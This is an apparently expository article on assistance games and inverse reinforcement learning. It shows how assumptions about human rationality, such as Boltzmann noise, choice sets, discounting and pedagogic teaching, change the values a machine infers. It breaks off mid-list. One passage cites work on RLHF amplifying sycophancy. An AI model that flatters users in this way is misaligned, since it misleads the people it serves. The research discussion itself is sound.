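# How the assumed model of human rationality shapes the values that assistance games infer

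## How an assistance game infers values, and where the human model enters

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing in advance what that person wants. The person and the machine act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's goals, which only the person knows, so the machine must infer them from what the person does. Researchers in artificial intelligence study these games as a model of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue people's goals when those goals are hard to write down.

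The inference in an assistance game belongs to a wider family of methods that work out what people want from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the algorithm instead observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, much as economists infer preferences from purchases. Every such method has to assume something about how people's wants affect their behaviour, and the values it infers depend on that assumption.

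A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, and an *action* is something an agent can do in that state. A *reward function* encodes a goal by assigning higher numbers to better outcomes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state. The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward an agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. A *prior* is a probability distribution over hypotheses before a piece of evidence arrives, and a *posterior* is the distribution afterwards.

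Suppose a person in a canteen chooses cake over salad. A machine that will order this person's lunch tomorrow has two hypotheses: cake is worth 1 to the person and salad 0, or the reverse. It starts with even odds. How far the choice should shift those odds depends on how likely the person is to choose the option they value more, which the machine can't learn from this choice alone.

### The parts of the game

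Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the game its standard definition, and their title (CIRL for short) is still a second name for it. The game has these parts:

- S, a set of world states.
- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the machine (R for "robot").
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
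- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, fixes what the human values.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. The world then moves to its next state, while θ stays fixed throughout the game. In the canteen example, Θ has two members, "values cake" and "values salad", and P₀ gives each a probability of one half.

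In an assistance game, only the human knows θ and the machine is uncertain about the reward, because people are bad at stating their objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the examples of King Midas and a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so it dumps the dirt out to clean it again. If a designer could characterise the right reward function, they could program it in, and on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' account no misalignment would remain. The machine also earns the *human's* reward, rather than adopting the human's tastes as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to help make the coffee, not to seek coffee for itself.

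It is still a strong assumption that the person knows θ. Somebody who has never tasted the cake doesn't yet know how much they will like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) relaxes the assumption by simulating people who learn the worth of their options as they go. It measures regret, the value lost compared with making the best choices. When the machine had a correct model of how the person was learning, its help lowered regret for most of the simulated learners. When it assumed that they already knew what their options were worth and only occasionally made mistakes, its help could leave them worse off than no help.

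Later versions of the game change other details. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) lets both players see only part of the world, while still only the human knows the reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets the game in the block-building world of Minecraft, where θ is the house the person has in mind, one of more than 10^400 possibilities; earlier experiments used around ten or fewer. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), θ can change from round to round. The assistant sees the human's action, replies to it, and then observes the reward the pair earned, so it can learn by trial and error which replies earn more reward. An assistant that can't observe the reward has to rely on the human's behaviour as its evidence.

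### The likelihood is the human model

Bayes' rule turns an observed action into a revised distribution over θ:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | state, θ) · P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one works out the right-hand side for every θ and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. P(θ) is the prior. The other factor, the likelihood, is the probability that a person with values θ would have acted as this person did. That factor is the human model. With an even prior over two hypotheses only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, and the posterior for "values cake" is

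P(cake | values cake) / [P(cake | values cake) + P(cake | values salad)].

The game's definition includes the prior but not the likelihood, which describes how a human with a given θ behaves, because the human's policy is half of the solution to the game. If the person and the machine could agree on a pair of policies before the person learned θ, the machine could use the person's agreed policy as the likelihood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". People already have their own habits, so someone has to describe those habits or estimate them from data.

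An error in the likelihood is hard to correct later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the machine's behaviour depends only on the current state and its posterior over θ. Everything the machine has learned from the person is in that posterior and entered it through the likelihood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this dependence on the whole human policy a distinctive feature of assistance games. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the more general point that any IRL algorithm needs what they call a behavioural model, which specifies how policies relate to rewards.

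Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a learner with unlimited data can discover how the environment works, since it can check its predictions against what happens next. It cannot discover the goal in the same way "without additional assumptions about the relationship between goals and behavior", because no one ever observes a reward parameter paired with an action.

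The human model also includes assumptions about which options the person had. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all human feedback as a choice from a set of options, which is often implicit. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen "off" over "carry on", even though no one listed those options. The machine has to guess what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may guess wrong. If the salad in the canteen had run out, the person would take cake with probability 1 on either hypothesis, so the likelihoods would be equal and the posterior would stay at one half. A machine that didn't know the salad had run out would still infer that the person prefers cake.

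### Boltzmann rationality

The usual way to fill in the likelihood is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q is the value of the action to a person with the θ under consideration, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Lunch is a single step, so Q is just the value of the dish. With β = 2, the weights for a person who values cake are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for cake and exp(0) = 1 for salad, so the probability that they choose cake is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. For a person who values salad, it is 0.12. Seeing the person choose cake once therefore raises the machine's probability that they value cake from 0.50 to 0.88.

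At β = 0, every option has the same probability regardless of its value. Cake then has probability one half under both hypotheses, so the posterior stays at 0.50 however many lunches the machine observes. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit a single choice of cake is enough to identify the person's preference. But if the person takes cake on Monday and salad on Tuesday, both hypotheses give that pair of choices probability zero in the limit, and the posterior is undefined because Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. With β = 2, the evidence from the two lunches cancels and the posterior returns to 0.50.

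A very high β also has a less obvious drawback. Suppose we add a hypothesis that the person likes both dishes equally, and initially treat it as just as likely as "values cake". An indifferent person takes cake half the time, however large β is, so seeing the person take one slice can never raise the probability of "values cake" above two-thirds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the general form of this bound and call it an inference ceiling.

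Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to test the effect of the assumed level of rationality. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, choosing a route that would be informative about the reward. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone on what it had inferred. They varied λ, their counterpart of β, in the robot's inference, and regret was lowest at intermediate values. With λ near zero, the robot learned nothing from the route, and with λ very large, it could not distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same optimal route.

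Boltzmann rationality is one of three standard behavioural models in IRL that Skalse and Abate list. The others are perfect optimality and maximal causal entropy, which assumes that the person earns reward while keeping behaviour as random as possible. Skalse and Abate suggest that maximal causal entropy may suit people who avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin, such as a slightly faster train journey with several tight connections. Boltzmann rationality is also used well beyond assistance games. Developers of chatbots use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, which is the same kind of choice as the one between cake and salad, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human choice in RLHF, usually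 with a single fixed β for the noise in everyone's choices.

β can also be negative. The formula then makes *worse* options exponentially more likely, and describes a person who systematically picks what they value less. No one proposes this as a general account of human beings. It matters because of what it does to the inference. With β = −2 a person who values salad takes cake with probability 0.88, and one slice moves the machine to 0.12 for "values cake".

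There are milder ways of being at odds with one's own values. Suppose the machine's model is that cake is tempting: people who value cake take it with probability 0.95, and people who value salad give in and take it with probability 0.80. The posterior after one slice is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 0.54. If the person takes cake on five days running, and the choices are independent once θ is fixed, the likelihoods multiply:

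| Human model | P(cake) if the person values cake | P(cake) if the person values salad | "Values cake" after one cake | "Values cake" after five cakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Tempted | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Boltzmann, β = −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |

The five lunches are the same in every row, but the machine becomes almost certain of opposite things under β = 2 and β = −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that has finished learning and now acts alone does best to maximise reward for its average estimate of θ. It therefore orders cake under β = 2 and under the tempted model, and salad under β = −2.

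The models also differ in how much a single exception changes the inference. If the person takes salad on the sixth day, the posterior for "values cake" stays above 0.999 under β = 2. Under the tempted model it drops from 0.70 to 0.37, and the order for tomorrow changes to salad, because resisting the cake is much stronger evidence under that model than yielding to it.

A longer record could not show whether β = 2 or β = −2 is right, because every possible sequence of lunches has the same probability for a cake-lover with β = 2 as for a salad-lover with β = −2. Five cakes in a row, for instance, has probability 0.53 for both. A longer record could count against the tempted model with these particular numbers. If the person took cake on 88 per cent of a thousand days, neither 0.95 nor 0.80 would fit well. But if the second figure were changed to 0.88, a tempted salad-lover would fit the record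 as well as the other two. More lunches therefore give a better estimate of how often the person takes cake, but they don't show whether the person values cake more than salad.

### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, a division that much of the later argument uses. The planner maps a reward function to behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, error and bias. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. To separate the inference problem from any shortage of data, they suppose that the machine knows the person's complete policy and can predict every action.

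If someone always chooses cake, many pairs of planner and reward fit that behavior. The planner might pick the best option with a reward for cake, or pick the worst option with a reward for salad. It might also take cake whatever the reward, in which case every reward function fits. A Boltzmann planner with negative β is a noisy version of the planner that picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), and the Boltzmann formula fits this definition because reversing the sign of β has the same effect as reversing the sign of every reward.

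A human model, in these terms, is a decision about p. The designer may fix one planner, such as Boltzmann with β = 2, and let the machine infer R alone. Or the designer may let the machine entertain many planners, in which case the likelihood becomes an average over them:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

This is more flexible, but it does not get rid of the assumption. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the sum is undefined without P(p), a prior over planners, so the designer who declines to choose a planner must choose a distribution over planners instead. (They go on to prove that a general preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right pair either.)

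### Milder ambiguities in the reward

IRL researchers knew that behaviour underdetermines reward long before anyone considered planners, and most of the ambiguities they knew of are less troublesome than those that planners introduce. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides these older problems into two kinds.

Representational unidentifiability, as Amin and Singh call it, arises because the same preferences can be expressed in different units. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the best course of action in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also use the term for the reward function that is constant everywhere, which no observation can rule out because it makes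 all behaviour optimal. They ask an algorithm to recover the reward only when the true reward is not constant, and only up to a choice of units.

Under Boltzmann rationality, adding 10 to the rewards of both dishes still changes nothing, but multiplying both rewards by 100 makes a person with β = 2 almost always choose the dish they value more. Dividing β by 100 at the same time restores every probability, because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. With any positive factor, this is again just a change of units. Multiplying both β and the rewards by −1 also leaves behaviour unchanged, but it reverses which of cake and salad the person prefers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, like Skalse and Abate, rule this out by defining β as positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value.

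The other kind, experimental unidentifiability, comes from a lack of variety in what the machine has observed. Suppose the cake is by the till and the salad is at the far end of the room. A person who takes cake may like cake or may dislike walking. The machine can't determine which from a hundred lunches with the same layout, but it can if the counters are moved. Amin and Singh show that a learner free to choose how actions lead to outcomes can recover the reward, up to units, from a number of environments that grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a checkable condition under which observing several experts, in different environments or with different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

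The 2016 assistance game is interactive, but *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that its human and machine share a single environment, so the usual ambiguity remains. Skalse and Abate find that, under each of the three standard behavioural models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but that the guarantee fails in a new environment. For example, a machine that cannot tell whether a person likes cake or dislikes walking can still do well in the canteen where it learned, but may choose badly in a different one.

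These remedies assume that the human model is correct. The person in Amin and Singh's experiments behaves optimally in every environment, and new environments are informative only because the learner is given this fact. Rearranging the canteen distinguishes a taste for cake from a dislike of walking, but it can't distinguish a person who maximises some reward from one who minimises its negative, because both would take the same route through any canteen.

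## The view that people can be treated as noisily rational

Researchers who assume Boltzmann rationality know that people have biases the formula leaves out. They use it because it allows for mistakes, has a single parameter, can be computed in large problems, and lets them treat almost anything a person does as evidence about that person's goals.

### From random choice to maximum entropy

The earliest IRL algorithms assumed that the person they observed behaved optimally, but records of real behaviour soon contradict that. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) explains that when people act imperfectly, or respond to something the machine's model of the world omits, there is often no reward function that makes their behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

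In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a theory of inconsistent choice in which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, someone who chooses cake three times as often as salad when those are the only dishes should still do so when soup is added.

Pitis (2026) shows in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that the exponential formula follows from a few assumptions. Suppose the odds of choosing one dish over another are some function ψ of the difference in their values. The odds of cake over soup equal the odds of cake over salad times the odds of salad over soup, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) for any two differences. If people also choose better dishes more often, ψ must be an exponential, exp(βd), with β above zero.

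Other assumptions lead to the same formula. In one model, random noise independently disturbs a person's sense of each option's value, and the person picks whichever option seems best. With three or more options, this model satisfies Luce's condition only if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which produces Boltzmann choices. Economists also derive the formula by assuming that attention takes effort. Pitis counts this convergence as evidence of the formula's importance, but several of the derivations share Luce's condition, so they are less independent than they look. Pitis also offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, which doesn't show that people choose that way.

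Ziebart and colleagues applied the idea to whole plans. They recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which is as spread out as those averages allow and so builds in no further preference. Under that distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

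They then predicted 7,403 trips left out of the training data. The predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes driven, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 75.3 per cent for a method that looks for a reward under which the observed route beats the others by a margin. The gain is modest, and the test measured the accuracy of the predicted routes, not of the inferred preferences about turns and roads.

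The method was also practical. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is infeasible on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The algorithm instead runs in polynomial time. It works backwards from the destination, keeping one total for each segment, and then forwards to calculate how often drivers can be expected to pass through each one.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model by starting from Herbert Simon's argument that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. They model this as a person whose average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε, and they look for the most spread-out pattern of choices with that average. The result is again the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each ε. In the canteen, β = 2 describes someone who loses an average of 0.12 of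 a point per lunch. A designer who knows only the average shortfall can use this result to decide what to assume, but it gives no reason to think that people's errors really are so evenly spread.

Noise can even help the inference. A perfectly rational person takes cake every day, whether they like it slightly more than salad or far more. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 takes it on 55 per cent of days if the gap in value is 0.1 and on 88 per cent if the gap is 1, so how often they choose salad indicates how strongly they prefer cake. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that Boltzmann behaviour can be arbitrarily more informative about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour. Assuming Boltzmann behaviour is also much more robust to errors in the human model than assuming optimality, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

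### Reading all behaviour as choice

By 2020, researchers were inferring rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and other kinds of feedback, each with its own method. Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula could cover most of them. They call a behaviour a *reward-rational choice* if a designer can supply a set C of options that the person was choosing from and a grounding function ψ that translates each option into something the robot does. The grounding function is necessary because the reward function r assigns values to the robot's behaviour, not to a push or a sentence. The probability that the person chooses option c is then proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))).

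One of their illustrations is a robot that crosses a room towards a goal, with a rug in the way. The person may or may not mind the robot going over the rug, and can reveal this in several ways:

| What the person does | Options, C | What an option stands for, ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Every route the person could have shown | That route |
| Compares two routes | The two routes | The route chosen |
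| Pushes the robot aside | Every push the person could have given | The planned route, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Press the button, or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or finishing the planned route |

Suppose the person presses the button just before the robot reaches the rug. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. The robot thinks it equally likely that the person doesn't mind it crossing the rug and that crossing reduces the value by 3, so finishing the route is worth either 1 or −2. With β = 2, the person would press the button with probability 0.12 if they didn't mind and 0.98 if they did. The press therefore raises the probability that they mind from 0.50 to 0.89, and the robot can use that result when it plans other routes.

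The option set also determines which preferences a person's behaviour can be evidence about. If the person chooses between a route over the rug and a route around it, and both end at the goal, the choice is evidence about whether they mind crossing the rug, but not about how much they value reaching the goal. A demonstration is evidence about both, because the person could also have taken routes that never reach the goal.

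Jeon and colleagues extend the scheme to spoken instructions, praise and punishment, and the state of a room before the robot arrives. For example, if a carpet lies on the shortest path and no one has walked on it, people have probably been avoiding it. The likelihoods of different kinds of feedback multiply just as those of repeated lunches do, so a machine can combine a demonstration from its training with a shutdown months later. The choice of feedback can also be evidence, since someone who pressed the off button could have given a gentle push instead. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the scheme to six kinds of feedback, including numerical ratings.

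### The same assumption in chatbot training

In RLHF, the likelihood of a person's judgement between two chatbot answers usually comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

This is Boltzmann choice with two options and β equal to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by adding logistic noise to the difference between two scores and setting the scale of the noise to one, so β no longer appears in the formula. Luce's argument does not support the formula when people see only pairs of options because, as Pitis notes, the argument needs three options to establish the exponential form.

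Recent work identifies several cases where the formula fails. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people's preferences can be circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, a, b, c and d. People prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent. These preferences form a circle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The log-odds of people's judgements, weighted by how often the chatbot gives each answer, favour a and b over c and d on average. Yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gives c and d the higher average score.

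Annotators also differ from one another. Raheja and Pochhi report a result that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mixture of tastes that produced them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Fitting a single reward to everyone can then act as what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a hidden social welfare function, weighing some people's interests against others' with weights nobody chose. Some answers may also not be comparable for the person judging them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who has to pick between such answers will look imperfectly rational to the machine, since they may pick differently on another day.

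The Boltzmann formula can mispredict choices when there are more than two options and some are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines eleven answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent and the eleventh answer 9 per cent. A person who sees only two real alternatives might choose the eleventh half the time, and a machine that expected 9 per cent would infer a strong preference for it. Economists address this with the nested logit model, which groups similar options and applies the Boltzmann formula within each group.

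### What the designer decides in advance

A designer who adopts the Boltzmann model still has to decide how large β is, whether it is the same for every task, which options the person considers, how far ahead they look and how steeply they discount the future. Each of these decisions affects the values the machine infers.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that earlier work mostly left β out, which sets it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. The machine uses β to infer how strongly a person prefers an option from how consistently they choose it. If a person takes cake over salad on 88 per cent of days, the machine infers that cake is worth 2 points more than salad at β = 1, 1 point more at β = 2, and half a point more at β = 4. With unlimited data on a single kind of choice, changing β only changes the units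 of reward. With only a few observations, the assumed β also affects how much weight the machine gives to a mistake. A person who values cake 1 point more than salad takes salad by mistake with probability 0.12 at β = 2, but 0.007 at β = 5, so a machine that assumes β = 5 will treat the mistake as strong evidence that the person prefers salad.

If the assumed β is too low, the machine learns slowly and stays uncertain. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, setting β too low did much less harm than setting it too high. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that, with few demonstrations, inference worked best when the assumed β was set below the true value.

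Using one β for everything makes a difficult choice look like one the person cares little about. Suppose that someone picks the better lunch 88 per cent of the time and the better pension 60 per cent of the time. With β = 2 for both, the machine infers a gap of 1 point between the lunches and 0.2 between the pensions, as if the choice of pension mattered a fifth as much as the choice of lunch. But pensions are hard to compare. If β for pensions is actually 0.1, the gap between them is about 4 points, and the choice of pension matters about four times as much as the choice of lunch.

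Ghosal and colleagues had seven people teach a machine its goals in a grid game by answering comparisons and by steering with slippery controls, and tested a separate value of β for each kind of feedback. For each round, they estimated β from the other rounds, in which the goal was known. This improved what the machine learned from steering but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is tiny, and the method requires telling people which goal to pursue, which an assistant can seldom do.

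Even when β is right, a machine can infer the wrong values if it is wrong about which options the person had, as it was when the salad had run out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. A machine that counts both packets as options infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

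Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of options, and the machine treated it as a choice from another set. They measured the loss relative to a machine given the person's real options. The median loss was zero, because most errors did not change what the machine did next. The mean loss was 0.23 when the machine's set contained all of the person's options plus a better one, as with the peanuts. It was 2.06 when the machine's set contained a better option but lacked some of the person's. The demonstrated route could then be the worst one in the machine's set, and in one such case the machine inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large option set, which makes these reversals rarer. That would not help with the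 peanuts, where the machine's set was already too large.

The inferred values also depend on whether the model assumes people choose between whole plans or one step at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. If drivers choose among whole routes, each has probability one third. If they choose turn by turn, the separate route has probability one half and the other two a quarter each. Under the turn-by-turn model, seeing someone take the separate route is therefore weaker evidence that they like it.

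The horizon is how far ahead the person looks. Suppose the salad brings a health benefit ten weeks later. If the machine assumes the person considers the whole coming year, choosing cake is evidence that they care little about their health. But if the person looks no further than this afternoon, the benefit doesn't affect their choice, so the choice is no evidence of how much they care about their health.

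The assumed discount rate has a more gradual effect. With a weekly discount factor γ, a health benefit worth h that arrives ten weeks later counts for γ¹⁰ · h at the moment of choosing. Suppose the machine is given the correct values for the pleasure of eating, 2 for cake and 0 for salad, assumes β = 2, and sees the person take cake on 88 per cent of days. Cake must then be worth 1 more than salad at the moment of choosing, so 2 − γ¹⁰ · h = 1, which means γ¹⁰ · h = 1. A discount factor of 0.99 gives h = 1.1, and one of 0.9 gives h = 2.9. The machine therefore infers that the health benefit is worth less than the pleasure of the cake in the first case and more in the second. If the person could have either one immediately, it would recommend the pleasure in the first case and the health benefit in the second. Estimates of how people discount vary widely, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of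 Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that the Boltzmann model, which tolerates any error in the size of β, is not robust to any error in the discount rate.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with short horizons, steep discounting and several other biases. A machine that assumed these people were noisily rational could end up with a worse estimate of their rewards than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior.

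### Noise as a deliberate simplification

Defenders of the model can accept most of these criticisms. They use noise to stand for the parts of human choice that no one can yet describe well enough to compute, and they expect to replace it piece by piece. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as "deliberately minimal". On this account, the model is a local approximation to a complex feedback process and does not depend on human values really being single numbers.

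Some of the replacements already exist. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to the person's current estimate of each option's worth, which approaches the true worth over time. Ordinary Boltzmann noise models a person who knows which option is best but sometimes fails to pick it, so it doesn't represent someone who is still learning which is best. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts β where an annotator is likely to be biased. The nested logit model handles near-duplicate options, and a designer can use it and keep the rest of the scheme.

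Ghosal and colleagues provide some evidence that the simple model can be useful even for behaviour it doesn't describe. They simulated short-sighted people and people who judge an experience by its most intense moment. No value of β reproduces either kind of behaviour exactly, but a fitted β still gave better inferences than the default of 1. Fitting β didn't improve inferences about people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The fitted model also often did much worse than one that included the true bias. Ghosal and colleagues warn against forcing all human behaviour into the formula.

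A refinement to the model of human rationality can be useful without being exact. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a machine that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength could still outperform one that assumed only noise. But the researchers had chosen the bias themselves, so they knew which kind to give the machine.

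## The view that people should be modelled as teachers

The usual Boltzmann model describes someone who acts as though no machine were watching. But in an assistance game, the person knows that the machine is watching and will use what it learns to help them. Some researchers therefore model people as teachers, who choose their actions partly to influence what the machine infers.

### Why an assistance game rewards teaching

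Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward already gives the person a reason to teach, so the game doesn't need a separate teaching goal. The machine can earn more of that reward once it knows θ, so the person gains by revealing θ. Making a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible, for example, is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. It is better to show the robot where the spare supplies are and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heating plate.

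"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a small game about making office supplies to prove that the best behaviour for someone working alone is not always best when a robot is learning from them. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. It initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

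A person who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this, and θ is really 0.49. If the person makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. At 0.51 per staple, the total is 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92. If the person makes one of each, their own work is worth 1, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 on their own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. By the same calculation, making one of each is better for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

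If the robot assumes that the person ignores it, the person therefore has a reason not to ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that speed up learning. In their grid simulation, with 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot's regret was lower after informative routes than after routes that only collected reward, although the robot used the same inference for both. A demonstrator who only collected reward could go straight to the best spot and stay there, while an instructive one visited other valuable places too.

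Teaching well is also harder than doing the task. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) objects that to teach a robot optimally, a person has to think about both the task and how the robot learns, so a near-optimal demonstration of the task may be easier to give.

### Interpreting actions as messages

If people do teach, a machine can learn more by expecting them to. Listeners rely on this kind of expectation all the time. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. The sentence would be literally true even if they had eaten all of it, but the listener infers that some is left, because otherwise the friend would have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic interpretation.

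Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, apply the idea to assistance games. They keep the Boltzmann formula but change what the person is taken to value:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

Here b is the robot's current belief about θ, and Q is the reward the pair can expect after these actions, including any benefit from changing that belief. The person wants the task to go well and teaches only as far as teaching helps. They also need to know roughly what the robot believes, and the model treats their errors about this as part of the noise.

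The formula is circular because an action's usefulness depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which actions people find useful. Fisac and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which the person's choices and the robot's interpretations fit each other, and compute it by working backwards from the end of the task.

In one simulation, a person wants to make soup with a robot that initially believes they want salad. Only the salad contains spinach. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A robot that expects the person to act as if the robot already knew the recipe never infers this. The person acts the same way in both cases, so the difference in the inferred goal comes only from the robot's model of the person.

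With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and its teacher cooked the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when the person ignored the robot's inferences and the robot expected this. When the person's choices were much noisier (β = 1), the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. The simulated person always behaved as the robot assumed, so the results measure the benefit of teaching when the robot's model of the person is correct.

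### Literal and pedagogic people and robots

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person who could reach their destination equally well by either route. Suppose it starts with even odds. The person and the robot can then reason at two levels:

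- The literal human, H0, simply pursues the goal. If the grass is fine to walk on, H0 takes either route with probability one half. If it is off limits, H0 takes the pavement.
- The literal robot, R0, assumes that it is watching H0. A walk on the grass proves that the grass is fine. After a walk on the pavement, the probability that it is fine is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third.
- The pedagogic human, H1, wants to teach R0. If the grass is fine, H1 always walks on it, because that leaves R0 in no doubt.
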